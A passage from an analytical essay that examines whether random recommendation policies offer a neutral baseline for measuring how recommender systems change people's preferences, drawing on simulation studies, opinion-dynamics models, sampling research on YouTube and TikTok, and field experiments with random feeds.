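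Australia may provide a partial comparison. Since December 2025, its law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Teenagers who lost an account have a history with recommenders, so they can help estimate W but not N. Younger children who reach 16 without ever having had an account would be more useful for estimating N. But the law restricts accounts, not recommenders, so a child may still be able to watch recommended videos without logging in. Because the law applies to all under-16s, researchers would have to compare them with older Australians or with children abroad, who differ in other ways.

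People who lived before feeds existed had never been exposed to recommenders, but their lives also differed from ours in other ways. A film viewer in 1995 had different films, news and friends from a viewer in 2026. Because nearly everyone in 2026 has been exposed and nobody in 1995 had been, the data can't separate the effect of recommenders from that of thirty years of other changes. Twitter's control group avoided this problem because its members kept the old timeline while everybody else had ranking. If a platform set up a similar group now, it would have to wait years for the results, and most members would already have a history with other recommenders.

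### Working backwards to a starting preference

If every suitable participant has already used a recommender, researchers can try to infer what people were like before they started. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to do this in an appendix to their 2022 paper. Their main method predicts how a person's preferences will develop from now on. They acknowledge that earlier policies may already have pushed some users' preferences to extremes, and that a forecast from that point misses some of the harm. So they also try to estimate how the person's preferences would have developed under another policy from their first day on the platform.

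The first step is to estimate the person's starting preferences, u₀. A neural network reads the later slates and choices and outputs a probability for each possible u₀. The researchers then combine these probabilities with what the person chose from the very first slate:

P(u₀ | all data) ∝ P(x₀ | u₀, s₀) · P(u₀ | later slates and choices).

Suppose that, based on the later data, someone is equally likely to have started as a politics enthusiast or with no particular interest. An enthusiast would have chosen a political video from the first slate with probability 0.8, and someone with no particular interest would have done so with probability 0.5. If the person did choose a political video, the probability that they started as an enthusiast rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%.

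A second network starts from this estimate and simulates the person's preferences under a different policy. It has no direct examples to learn from, because the same person is never observed under two policies over the same period. Carroll and colleagues instead train it to reproduce what people actually did, given only their estimated starting preferences and their history up to each step, and then use it to simulate a policy those people never had.

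In simulation, the method estimated users' starting preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used full knowledge of how their preferences change. Its predictions of how the same users would have developed under random recommendations were somewhat worse than its other predictions, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated starting point and to the change of policy. The method recovers only a person's starting preferences, not the rest of their internal state, such as their beliefs about what the feed will show next. All the simulated histories were ten steps long and began with the user's first slate, so the records always included the moment the method was trying to reconstruct.

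### When ratings reveal where someone began

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, ask when such a reconstruction of a person's initial preferences is possible in principle. They want to design recommenders that leave people's preferences where they started, which requires knowing what those preferences were. In their model, a person's rating of an item is again the dot product of the person's preferences and the item's d features. Each item a person rates also shifts their preferences according to a known rule, so the next rating measures preferences that have already changed.

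They prove that the ratings identify the starting preference locally if the items shown span all d dimensions. With three features, such as humour, violence and politics, spanning them requires at least three items, none of which is a mixture of the other two. "Locally" means that any small change in the starting preference would change at least one rating, though a very different starting preference might still produce the same ratings.

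Suppose a recommender has shown two people only comedies and thrillers with no political content. In this model, if one loves political films, the other hates them equally strongly, and their other tastes match, they would give identical ratings to everything they saw. Personalised recommenders tend to avoid items a person seems unlikely to enjoy, so their records may well lack the variety the proof requires. Random recommendations would provide that variety much sooner.

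The proof also assumes that the researcher knows exactly how each item changes preferences and that ratings contain no noise. Dean and Morgenstern leave to future work the task of estimating starting preferences from noisy ratings, along with the possibility that preferences change for reasons other than recommendations. Noise could be a serious problem even with very varied items. Suppose that two people use the same recommender and the difference between their tastes shrinks by 2% a week, as in the fading example. After two years, a starting difference of 20 percentage points has shrunk to 2.4. Recovering the original differences means multiplying today's by about 8, so a 1-point error in measuring today's preference becomes an error of about 8 points in the reconstructed one. After ten years, the same error would grow to more than 36,000 points on a scale that ends at 100. The early part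 of the record is therefore far more useful than the later part, but researchers are most likely to lack it.

### Preference pollution

What a recommender displays may also affect the ratings people give after they have watched, heard or read something. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) call this unintended effect preference pollution. Many systems treat these ratings as the truth about what people like, and use them both to check past predictions and to make new ones.

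Adomavicius and colleagues review experiments in which researchers raised or lowered the predicted ratings they showed people. On a five-star scale, a change of one star in the prediction moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes, and even when people gave their rating immediately after watching. In other experiments, participants named a price for songs they had just sampled, and an extra star in the prediction raised the price by almost 20%. None of the seven display designs tested removed the bias, although graphical displays reduced it.

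The error in ratings doesn't necessarily grow as the system learns from ratings it has influenced. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars unprompted, but the system displays a prediction of 5. If their rating shifts by 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction, they give the film 3.7. If the system then predicts 3.7 for a similar film, they give that one about 3.2, and the error soon disappears. But if the company adds a star to every prediction it displays, the ratings settle about half a star too high. An analyst who took those ratings at face value would think the person had always liked such films more than they really did.

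Preference pollution is a bias in the ratings people state, so it doesn't show that someone who rates a film higher would choose more films of that kind next month. Adomavicius and colleagues add that researchers have rarely checked whether the bias lasts even a day. It also seems to require a displayed predicted rating, because lists of recommended items without predicted ratings produced no discernible bias. A feed like TikTok's, which doesn't show users how much they are predicted to enjoy each video, may therefore cause little or no such bias.

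Adomavicius and colleagues describe another problem that is probably more serious for such feeds. People mostly rate or click on what a recommender shows them, and it mostly shows them items it predicts they will like, so the missing data are not missing at random. Researchers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to items that had a small chance of appearing. But an item that had no chance of appearing has no ratings to weight, which is the positivity problem for items instead of people.

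### A log starts later than a life with recommenders

Carroll and colleagues' method aims to recover the preferences someone had when they started using one platform, so even a perfect reconstruction goes back only to the first entry in that platform's log. The invented viewer spent 20% of their time on politics when the two years of records began. If they had already used other apps for ten years, those apps' recommenders may have raised it from 10% or lowered it from 30%. We can't tell which from the new platform's records, because the viewer would have arrived with the same tastes either way.

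Combining the logs of every platform would help, but few people could supply them all, and even complete logs would omit recommendations that reached a person through friends. An analyst can still say what one platform has done since a person joined it, using the tastes they had when they joined as the starting point. It would be a mistake to treat those tastes as uninfluenced by any recommender.

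A random policy that begins today has the same limitation. The person whom years of recommendations have moved by 0.5 standard deviations could get either seven more weeks of the same recommender or seven weeks of random content. Assuming for now that random content has no effect of its own and the old shift fades by 2% a week, the difference at the end is again 0.066. A company that ran this comparison would conclude that its recommender hardly changes anyone, because 87% of the earlier shift would still be present in both groups. To measure the full 0.5, the company would have had to start the random policy before the person first used the recommender.

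## Random over which items, and with what weights

To run a random policy, a company needs a list of videos and a probability of drawing each one. The instruction "show items at random" specifies neither. Carroll and colleagues could leave both unspecified because their simulated catalogue holds equal amounts of every kind of content. On a real platform, some kinds are far more common than others, so different ways of drawing at random give very different feeds.

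### A catalogue of 1,000 videos

Suppose a small platform has 1,000 videos: 700 on games, 200 on news and 100 on music. Its recommender shows people 50% games, 45% news and 5% music. One random policy gives every video the same chance, so 70% of what it shows is games. A second picks one of the three topics with equal probability and then a random video on that topic, so about 33% is games. Neither policy uses anyone's history. The share of games under the recommender is 20 percentage points lower than under the first policy and about 17 points higher than under the second.

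The policy could reasonably draw videos in other ways. Suppose 20 people make the games videos, 30 make the news and 50 make the music. If the policy picks a creator first and then one of their videos, the share of games falls to 20%, because each games creator has uploaded 35 videos on average and each musician only two. The policy could also weight videos by their past views. If games and music videos have 1,000 views each and news videos have 3,000 each, half of the draws are games.

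| Random draw | Games | News | Music | Recommender's effect on the share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every video equally likely | 70% | 20% | 10% | −20 points |
| Every topic equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | +17 points |
| Every creator equally likely | 20% | 30% | 50% | +30 points |
| In proportion to past views | 50% | 43% | 7% | 0 |

The recommender may have had a large effect despite the zero in the last row. If it has shown people 50% games for years, about half of their views will be of games, whatever they would have watched otherwise. A random draw weighted by past views then mostly reproduces the recommender's own choices, so the comparison shows little difference however large the recommender's effect has been.

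These figures describe only what people see. If people's tastes respond at all to what they see, their interest in games will probably develop differently under the four draws, and the induced preference shift could change sign too.

The weights also matter in real data. *Majority Rules* (Matsumoto, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) found that 8.4% of TikTok videos about Israel and Hamas took a pro-Israel stance, but that these videos got 12.0% of the views. A feed in which 10% of the videos on the subject were pro-Israel would have more of them than a random draw that weights all videos equally, but fewer than a draw weighted by views. The choice hardly matters for abortion, where pro-life videos were 3.2% of the total and got 3.0% of the views.

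### Bertrand's chords

A random draw that gives each topic equal weight also depends on how the topics are defined. If an analyst splits games into seven genres of 100 videos each and lists news and music as the other two topics, games make up 78% of the draw. If the analyst instead treats games as one topic and merges news and music into "everything else", the same game videos make up 50%.

Philosophers know this as a difficulty with the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when no evidence favours one. In the best-known example, from 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than the triangle's side. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two endpoints at random. It is 1/2 if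 you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random from the area inside the circle.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that the question has one answer. He reasoned that Bertrand didn't mention the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them, and that only the second method passes this test. Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* concludes that this solution fails and that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. Alon Drory later argued that Jaynes's test can give any of the three answers, depending on whether one imagines throwing straws at the circle, spinning a pointer or throwing darts.

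Videos, unlike chords, are finite in number, so a draw can weight each one equally, but the result then depends on how uploaders divide their footage into videos. If the games creators cut each of their videos in two, games would go from 700 of 1,000 videos (70%) to 1,400 of 1,700 (82%), with no new footage. Weighting by the minute gives different results again. In a set of random samples from YouTube, English videos averaged 635 seconds and Hindi ones 196. In a catalogue with equal numbers of each at those average lengths, Hindi videos would make up half of a draw by video and about 24% of a draw by minute.

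Random baselines are still possible. Bertrand's question has a definite answer once someone specifies how to draw the chord, and a company could run any row of the table as an experiment. But we can't call a draw neutral just because its designer had no reason to favour any item.

### What a uniform draw looks like

YouTube doesn't offer researchers a random sample of its videos, so they have had to make their own. Each video's identifier stands for what appears to be a random number between zero and about 18.4 quintillion. For *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) guessed identifiers and kept those that led to a public video. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that they needed more than a billion guesses for each video they found, and months of computing to collect about 10,000. They were already using shortcuts that,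 according to *How big is YouTube?*, made the search roughly 32,000 times as efficient. The researchers have since switched to a faster method that gives similar results.

A random sample of YouTube videos looks little like the YouTube most people know. The median video has 41 views. About 4% of videos have no views, and about 4% have more than 10,000. English is the most common language, at 28%, and about twenty languages have at least 1% each. *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) adds that sixteen videos had more than half of all the views in the first sample.

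Even the share of gaming videos in that sample is uncertain. Uploaders had put a bit under 13% of the videos in the "gaming" category and almost 56% in "people and blogs", which is the default. When the researchers watched some of the videos and sorted them by hand, they found that nearly 30% were about video games. So a draw that gave each topic equal weight would depend on whose labels it used.

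McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, compared random samples in four languages, which they collected in 2023 and 2024.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median views | 38 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Videos with more than 10,000 views | 3.7% | 4.3% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Share of views going to the top 1% of videos | 85% | 87% | 94% | 86% |
| Median length in seconds | 119 | 148 | 29 | 98 |
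| Shorts, YouTube's short vertical or square videos | 25% | 25% | 58% | 31% |

A uniform draw from the English sample picks a video from the most-viewed 1% once in a hundred tries, while a draw weighted by views picks one about 85 times in a hundred. Videos with 100 views or fewer make up 65% of uniform draws, but they must make up less than 1% of view-weighted draws, because the average English video has more than 7,600 views.

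In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) collected nearly every post from one full hour, plus every post from one minute of each hour of a day, since a single hour would favour countries where people were awake at the time. They estimate that people posted 269 million times that day. Children appeared in 18% of videos, and at least 0.5% of posts contained AI-generated material. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026), in *TubeStats and TokStats*, report that most TikTok videos come from outside the United States and that the app is now most popular in Asia.

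People's feeds are very different from a uniform random draw. For *SILC* (2026), 100 TikTok users donated about six months of their viewing histories. They saw 332 videos a day on average, and the popularity of those videos was so unequal that different users were likely to have seen some of the same ones. If two people each drew 332 videos at random from a day's 269 million posts, they would have a video in common about once in 2,400 days. On YouTube, videos on the Trending list had a median of 437,571 views when they first appeared there, according to *Global YouTube Trending Dataset (2022-2025)* (2025). That is more than ten thousand times the median for the whole site.

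A uniform draw doesn't resemble what people saw or read before the internet either. Television schedulers, cinema owners and booksellers all chose what to offer, mostly in a language their customers spoke. The nearest pre-internet equivalent may be a collection in Budapest that Zuckerman and McGrady describe. It includes 100,000 faulty photographs from 1985 to 1988 that technicians at a state photo laboratory held back because customers had asked for only the good ones. The photographs are a valuable record of everyday life in Hungary, but people there didn't look through random selections of them for entertainment.

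Zuckerman and McGrady's team watched random YouTube videos. They saw a used BMW for sale, a woman singing a hymn in church and snow falling outside a living-room window, but mostly they didn't understand what they were watching. If people watched such videos for two years, we might well learn more about how they react to boredom and foreign languages than about what they would have liked without a recommender. Zheng and colleagues mention Habib and Nithyanand's audit of YouTube's recommendations, which used a random sample as an "unbiased baseline". The sample fairly represents what YouTube stores, which differs from what an uninfluenced person would watch.

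### What the platform has already done to the items

A company would probably not show its users a uniform draw. Brown describes software that picks about 500 candidates for ranking, and the easiest way to make a feed "random" is to shuffle those. Similarly, Netflix's random variations are small changes to recommendations that its software would have made anyway.

Shuffling candidates leaves most of the personalisation in place. If 400 of one viewer's 500 candidates are about games, and 100 of another's are, their shuffled feeds are 80% and 20% games. Comparing the normal feed with the shuffled one would therefore measure only the effect of the final ranking. The selection of the 500 candidates, which may well matter more, would be part of the baseline.

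Outsiders can't rely on a platform's own "random" setting either. TikTok offers one in its research interface, which approved researchers use to request data. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit in which more than 55% of the videos it returned had been posted on a Saturday. If people posted evenly through the week, the figure would be about 14%, so the sample was almost certainly not random. *WhichTok?* (2026) found that the setting returned only 180 to 200 different videos per query in a test, while the ordinary setting returned between 13,875 and 50,073 in the main comparison, though a small sample can still be random.

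Some filtering is easy to justify. Many uploaders seem to have meant their videos for family or a few friends, and they might be horrified if a platform showed their children to strangers in an experiment. Even McGrady's samples leave out private and unlisted videos. Every random baseline therefore draws from a filtered list, and researchers should report who filtered it and how.

A complete list wouldn't remove the platform's influence, because people made many of the videos with the platform in mind. YouTube launched Shorts in India in 2020, soon after the Indian government banned TikTok. In McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman's comparison of languages, more than half of the Hindi videos date from 2023, and 16% of all the Hindi videos are exactly 15 seconds long. The researchers attribute this growth largely to the ban. English videos have become shorter too, with a median of 31 seconds for those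 uploaded in 2023. A uniform draw now contains many clips in a format that platforms have promoted.

Suppose the invented platform's recommender rewarded people for making games videos, so 700 of its 1,000 videos are about games, when 400 in every 1,000 would have been without it. Researchers can draw only from the existing catalogue, and the recommender's 50% share of games videos is 20 percentage points below what a uniform draw from it would give. That same 50% is 10 points above what a uniform draw would give from the catalogue that would have existed without the recommender.

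The recommender hasn't influenced all videos equally, though. Zuckerman and McGrady found classified ads, homework assignments and recordings of condo board meetings, whose makers plainly weren't trying to get them recommended. Such videos are common in a uniform draw but almost absent from one weighted by views, where professional creators dominate. The uniform draw therefore reflects less of the recommender's influence, but it also looks less like what people choose to watch.

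### Agreeing on one weighting

Arguably, researchers only need to pick a weighting and stick to it, just as geographers measure mountains from an agreed sea level even though they could have chosen a different one. For example, researchers could agree to give equal weight to every video that was public on a certain date. Two teams that followed this rule would use the same baseline, and readers would know what "random" meant in their results.

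For some purposes it doesn't even matter which weighting they agree on. If Y(π₁) and Y(π₂) are a person's preferences under two recommenders and Y(b) is the preference under the random baseline, then

[Y(π₁) − Y(b)] − [Y(π₂) − Y(b)] = Y(π₁) − Y(π₂),

and the baseline drops out. Some claims about a single recommender also survive a change of weights. The invented platform's recommender shows more news and less music than any of the four draws, though it beats the draw by views by only 2 points in each case.

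The choice does matter when a company asks which recommender is closer to random, for example to decide which to investigate. Suppose a second recommender shows 40% games. It is further than the first from the draw by video (30 points versus 20) but closer to the draw by topic (7 versus 17). Agreeing on which draw to use would settle which recommender the company flags, but wouldn't show which has changed people more.

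Agreeing on a baseline also doesn't mean that people would have watched 70% games if left to themselves. Similarly, 5 degrees Celsius isn't warm just because scientists agreed to put zero at the freezing point of water.

Catalogues change quickly. A list of Hindi videos frozen at the end of 2022 would have missed about half of those on YouTube a year later. But if researchers keep the list up to date, the platform can change the baseline without changing its recommender. For example, if YouTube deleted every English video with ten views or fewer, 28% of English videos would drop out of a uniform draw, and hardly any viewer would notice a change in their feed.

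## How random exposure changes preferences

However a company weights its random draw, people still watch the content it selects, and watching can change what they like. Seeing fifty cooking videos can change someone's preferences whether a recommender chose them to keep that person watching or a random number generator did. The random-policy baseline therefore doesn't show preferences unaffected by content.

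### Towards what people like, away from what they don't

Dean and Morgenstern describe a person's preferences as an arrow pₜ of length 1 and each item as another such arrow, qₜ. After the person has consumed the item, the preference moves in two steps:

p̃ₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η (pₜ · qₜ) qₜ, and then pₜ₊₁ = p̃ₜ₊₁ / ‖p̃ₜ₊₁‖.

As before, the dot product pₜ · qₜ measures how much the person likes the item. The preference moves towards the item if the product is positive and away if it is negative. Stronger feelings cause larger moves, and the step size η scales all of them. The second step shrinks the arrow back to length 1, so a person who becomes more interested in one thing becomes less interested in others. The rule is a form of biased assimilation, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing views and reject what doesn't.

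Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced the rule in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* to model political and advertising campaigns that reach everybody at once. In the random case, the model draws one message at each step from all possible directions with equal probability and shows it to the whole population. They proved that any two people then almost surely end up in either complete agreement or complete opposition. If the starting opinions are spread symmetrically, the population splits into two camps of about equal size.

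The proof follows the angle between two people's opinions. The expected change in this angle from a random message is zero, but the angle keeps moving until it settles at 0°, where the two people agree about everything, or 180°, where they disagree about everything. Because the expected angle never changes, two people who start 60° apart have a one in three chance of ending up as opposites (180° × 1/3 = 60°). The two camps' opinions still keep moving indefinitely with each new message.

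This result depends on several conditions:

- Everybody sees the same messages in the same order.
- The messages come equally from all directions.
- Nothing else influences people, and nobody joins or leaves the population.
- A message and its exact opposite have the same effect, so an attack on football makes a fan keener on football, just as praise would.

Hązła and colleagues admit that the last assumption may look cynical. They point to an experiment in which social media users assigned to follow accounts with opposing views often became more extreme, but they also cite research in which contact with conflicting views reduced polarisation.

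The bias also has to be strong enough. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012) models the opinion of a person in unchanging surroundings as a number between 0 and 1. If the person's bias is above a certain level, the opinion moves to 0 or 1, depending on which side of a threshold it started. If the bias is below that level, the opinion moves to the threshold and stays there.

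People can also polarise without a shared feed. Alidou, Baligács and Hazła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, proved that a similar rule splits people into two opposite groups when they hear only one another's opinions, however many topics there are.

The condition about shared messages matters most for recommenders, because a random recommender would normally make a separate draw for each person. Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, note that with two topics and items from all directions, a person's opinion is equally likely to point in any direction in the long run. If everyone has a separate random feed, the population should therefore spread out evenly instead of forming two camps. But people's final tastes would then be unrelated to their initial tastes, which is odd for a baseline meant to represent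 natural change.

### Two topics and a thousand items

The arithmetic is simplest when the catalogue has only two kinds of item, such as cooking and football, that are perpendicular (a cooking item has no football in it, and vice versa). In this example, many identical people start with preferences of (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is for cooking. The step size is 0.5, and each person gets a separate feed in which each item is equally likely to be cooking or football.

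Suppose the first item is cooking. Its dot product with the preference is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number and gives (1.2, 0.6). Shrinking this to length 1 gives about (0.894, 0.447). The ratio of cooking to football has gone from 4/3 to 2, which is an increase by a factor of 1.5. Every cooking item has this effect on the ratio, and every football item divides it by 1.5. After any number of items,

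ratio = (4/3) × 1.5ᴰ,

where D is the number of cooking items so far minus the number of football items. The logarithm of the ratio starts at about 0.29 and goes up or down by 0.41 with each item. It is a random walk, like the winnings of someone who bets the same amount on every toss of a fair coin.

| | At the start | After 100 items | After 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour cooking by more than ten to one | 0% | 31% | 44% |
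| Favour football by more than ten to one | 0% | 24% | 41% |
| In between | 100% | 45% | 15% |
| Average logarithm of the ratio | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Average preference for cooking | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Average preference for football | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

About 55% of these people strongly favour one topic after 100 random items, and about 85% do after 1,000. They started out identical and had the same recommender, so they differ only in which items they happened to be shown. An analyst who tracked the average log-ratio would report that the feed had no effect, even though no one can be back at the starting point after 101 items, because an odd number of equal steps can't cancel out.

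The last two rows are also misleading. Most people have become devoted to one of the two topics, but the rows make it look as if the population has lost some interest in both.

The random-policy baseline is therefore a distribution of possible preferences, and its average may not match anyone's preferences. In the earlier example, the invented viewer's interest in politics was 50% under the actual recommender and 45% under random content. Suppose the 45% is an average of two equally likely outcomes, 85% and 5%. The recommender's effect is still +5 points on average. But compared with the outcome this viewer would actually have had under random content, the effect is either −35 or +45 points, and we can't tell which.

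Gaitonde and colleagues analysed this perpendicular case in general. They proved that at any late date a person is very probably close to one topic, but never settles there permanently. The person returns to an even balance between the two topics infinitely often, so someone devoted to football today will eventually be undecided again and may then turn to cooking. How far people's preferences have moved therefore depends on when the researcher measures them.

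How far random exposure moves preferences also depends on whether people stay equally impressionable. Dean and Morgenstern consider a second version of the rule, in which the step size shrinks as the person consumes more. If the step is 0.5 for the first item, 0.25 for the second, a sixth for the third and so on, the standard deviation of the log-ratio levels off at about 0.55, and almost nobody would ever reach a ratio of ten to one. With constant steps, the standard deviation is already 4.1 after 100 items. The theory doesn't determine which version is closer to real people, and it may well vary with age, with teenagers closer to the constant-step version and pensioners closer to the shrinking-step one.

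The model also allows for a recommender that changes people less than random content does. If the catalogue included an item at exactly (0.8, 0.6), a recommender could always show these people that item, and their preferences would never move. Dean and Morgenstern point out that this would be ideal both for pleasing people and for leaving their tastes alone. Measured against the random baseline, such a recommender would appear to have shifted nearly everybody, although only the random content had changed anyone's preferences.

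### Random recommendations as the source of "natural" preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, encountered the same problem while trying to build a recommender that has no incentive to manipulate anyone. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what we want it to be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are a typical example. The paper proposes training a system only on rewards it doesn't get by changing the delicate part.

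Calculating what a recommender's rewards would have been if people's preferences had developed "naturally" requires a definition of natural. One definition that has been tried is how preferences develop under a uniformly random policy. The training program simulates what users' preferences would have become under random recommendations. It then scores the recommender by how many clicks it would have got from users with those preferences, so the recommender can't raise its score by changing what the real users like.

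A simulation tested the idea with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever topic they see, and users who click become more active on the platform. Every ten steps, the program replaces the recommenders that got the fewest clicks with copies of those that got the most, which normally rewards recommenders for making users more predictable. With the new objective, users' preferences drifted more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Two other definitions of natural preferences worked nearly as well as the one based on the random policy. One kept preferences as they were at the start, and the other assumed that each type of user slowly becomes more interested in its favourite topic.

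Farquhar and colleagues also ran a completely random recommender that learned nothing, and the preferences of its users drifted too. The drift is no surprise, since these users like a topic more after seeing it, but it means that the "natural" preferences in the experiment were partly a product of random recommendation. (Tastes in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also moved under the random policy.)

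The paper calls the missing property stability. A delicate part of the world is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable in this way, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. Removing a recommender's incentive to change preferences is enough to make it safe if preferences are stable, but otherwise the recommender can still do damage by accident.

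A random policy acts without any aim, so using it as a baseline assumes that preferences are stable under aimless actions. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can show that something is unstable, but stability is hard to prove and comes in degrees.

The paper defines stability as the absence of harm. The simulated users' preferences drifted, but the paper acknowledges not knowing what good preferences for them would be. Some drift may be harmless or even welcome, as when someone discovers jazz by accident. The experiment shows that random recommendations can change preferences in a simulation designed to allow it, but not whether the change is bad.

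### Familiarity, boredom and unwanted content

All these models assume a rule for how exposure changes people. Psychologists have studied the effects of exposure directly since 1968, when Robert Zajonc reported a series of experiments with nonsense words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of strangers. Participants saw some of them up to 25 times and others rarely or never, and tended to prefer the ones they had seen more often, even though nobody had given them any reason to. Zajonc called this the mere-exposure effect.

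Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments confirmed the effect, with an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking. But a 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking typically rises with the first repetitions and later falls.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to a random feed. In the laboratory, people see the same face or word repeatedly, but someone who gets random videos from a catalogue of millions will rarely see one twice. They will repeatedly see broader features, such as the same language, format or editing style. If familiarity works at that level, random content should make people slightly fonder of whatever is common in the catalogue, including things they would never have looked for, and their tastes would change without a recommender aiming for it.

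Mere exposure and biased assimilation also predict different reactions to unwanted items, which are common in a random feed. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, someone who dislikes wrestling dislikes it more after each match they see, whereas if mere exposure dominates, they gradually come to dislike it less. Zajonc mostly used materials that people had no strong feelings about, so his results are a better guide to reactions to a video in an unfamiliar style than to a speech by a politician the viewer detests. The evidence on exposure to opposing political views is mixed, which suggests that both reactions occur.

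Boredom works in the opposite direction from the pull in the model. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people who get very similar recommendations soon tire of them, and note that their rule leaves this out. To include it, suppose each cooking item divides the ratio of cooking to football by 1.5 and each football item multiplies it by 1.5. With the random feed, every figure in the table stays the same, because a lead of six cooking items is exactly as likely as a lead of six football items, so it doesn't matter which of them raises the ratio. The change would matter much more with a recommender that responds to what people like.

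How far preferences spread under random content may therefore depend less on the direction of people's reactions than on how long those reactions last. Boredom, for example, usually wears off. If someone is sick of cooking videos on Monday but enjoys them again by Friday, the steps of the random walk don't accumulate, and their preferences stay close to where they began.

### People who got random feeds

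Several published datasets record how people respond to random items, because engineers use them to correct the bias in ordinary recommendation logs. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the main ones. In one from Yahoo, 5,400 people each rated ten random items, and in another, 290 people each rated 16. Both contain ratings from only one occasion, so they can't show whether preferences changed. Yahoo also showed random news articles tens of millions of times, but it removed the user IDs before releasing the data, so researchers can't follow a reader from one day to the next.

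KuaiRand comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks in spring 2022, the app occasionally replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a set of 7,583, without telling users. The dataset follows 27,285 people, who saw an average of 43 random videos each. They also got about 11,800 ordinary recommendations each over the month that the data cover, so the random videos are unlikely to be the main reason for any change in their tastes that month.

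Gao and colleagues didn't look for changes in taste, but other researchers could. Chance alone determines who sees a random video, such as a clip about fishing, so researchers could compare what users who saw it and users who didn't watched in the following days. However, Kuaishou's recommender may also show more fishing videos to people who enjoyed the clip. If so, the recommender would have caused part of any lasting difference.

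*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that replaced the whole feed. Kalra worked with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From 10 February 2023 until the end of the year, two million randomly chosen users got random posts instead of personalised ones, while six million others kept the usual algorithm. None of them knew about the experiment. The main analysis covers the first month and about 232,000 active users of the Hindi version.

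| In the first month | Usual algorithm | Change with random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | almost 7 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −14% |
| "Toxic" posts viewed | 19 | −27% |
| "Toxic" posts shared | | −20% |

(A post counts as toxic if software from Google rates it as fairly likely to drive people out of a discussion. Many of the political ones attacked India's Muslim minority.)

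Time spent fell much more than the number of posts viewed, so people spent about a quarter less time per post. They also logged in less often and were more likely to leave the platform, though Kalra found that few did. People used the search box more, some of them to find content the feed no longer showed, but searches still accounted for only about one in 10,000 posts viewed. The people who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment cut their viewing the most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other apps.

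None of this means that the tastes of people on the random feed had changed. When they did see a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than people with the usual algorithm, as we would expect if they wanted a few such posts a week to forward to friends and now had fewer to choose from. A survey of more than 8,000 users also found the two groups' political attitudes indistinguishable after the experiment, when the random group had been assigned to random posts for almost eleven months. The survey was large enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

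Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they do online. In the model behind this conclusion, a 1% fall in the toxic content people see lowers their sharing of it by only 0.16%. But the model assumes that each user's tastes are fixed and that the feed can affect only what users consider acceptable to share, so the figure isn't evidence that tastes don't change. The survey is better evidence, though it measured political attitudes rather than tastes in content.

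Users' exposure to random content was also small. Indians who use social media spend about 142 minutes a day on it, according to a figure Kalra quotes, or about 73 hours a month. The users in the experiment normally spent about 7 hours a month on this platform, and random posts cut that to 4.5. If their use of social media was otherwise typical, more than nine-tenths of it was on other apps, most of which presumably kept recommending content as usual. People who saw only random content for a year might have turned out quite differently. But the experiment suggests such people would be hard to find, since the users whose feeds changed most were the quickest to go elsewhere.

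A later summary, Kalra (2026), in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, attributes the fall in toxic views mainly to people with a strong interest in such content using the platform less. This makes the experiment harder to use as a baseline for comparing the two groups' tastes, because people given the random feed also watched somewhat less on the platform than people with the usual feed, and some watched more on a rival platform.

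### Undirected, even if not inert?

A defender of the random baseline might accept that random content affects people but argue that it doesn't push them in any particular direction. On this view, its effects are noise, which averages out over enough people. If a recommender's users all end up with similar preferences while the preferences of people shown random content vary widely, the recommender must have pushed its users toward those preferences.

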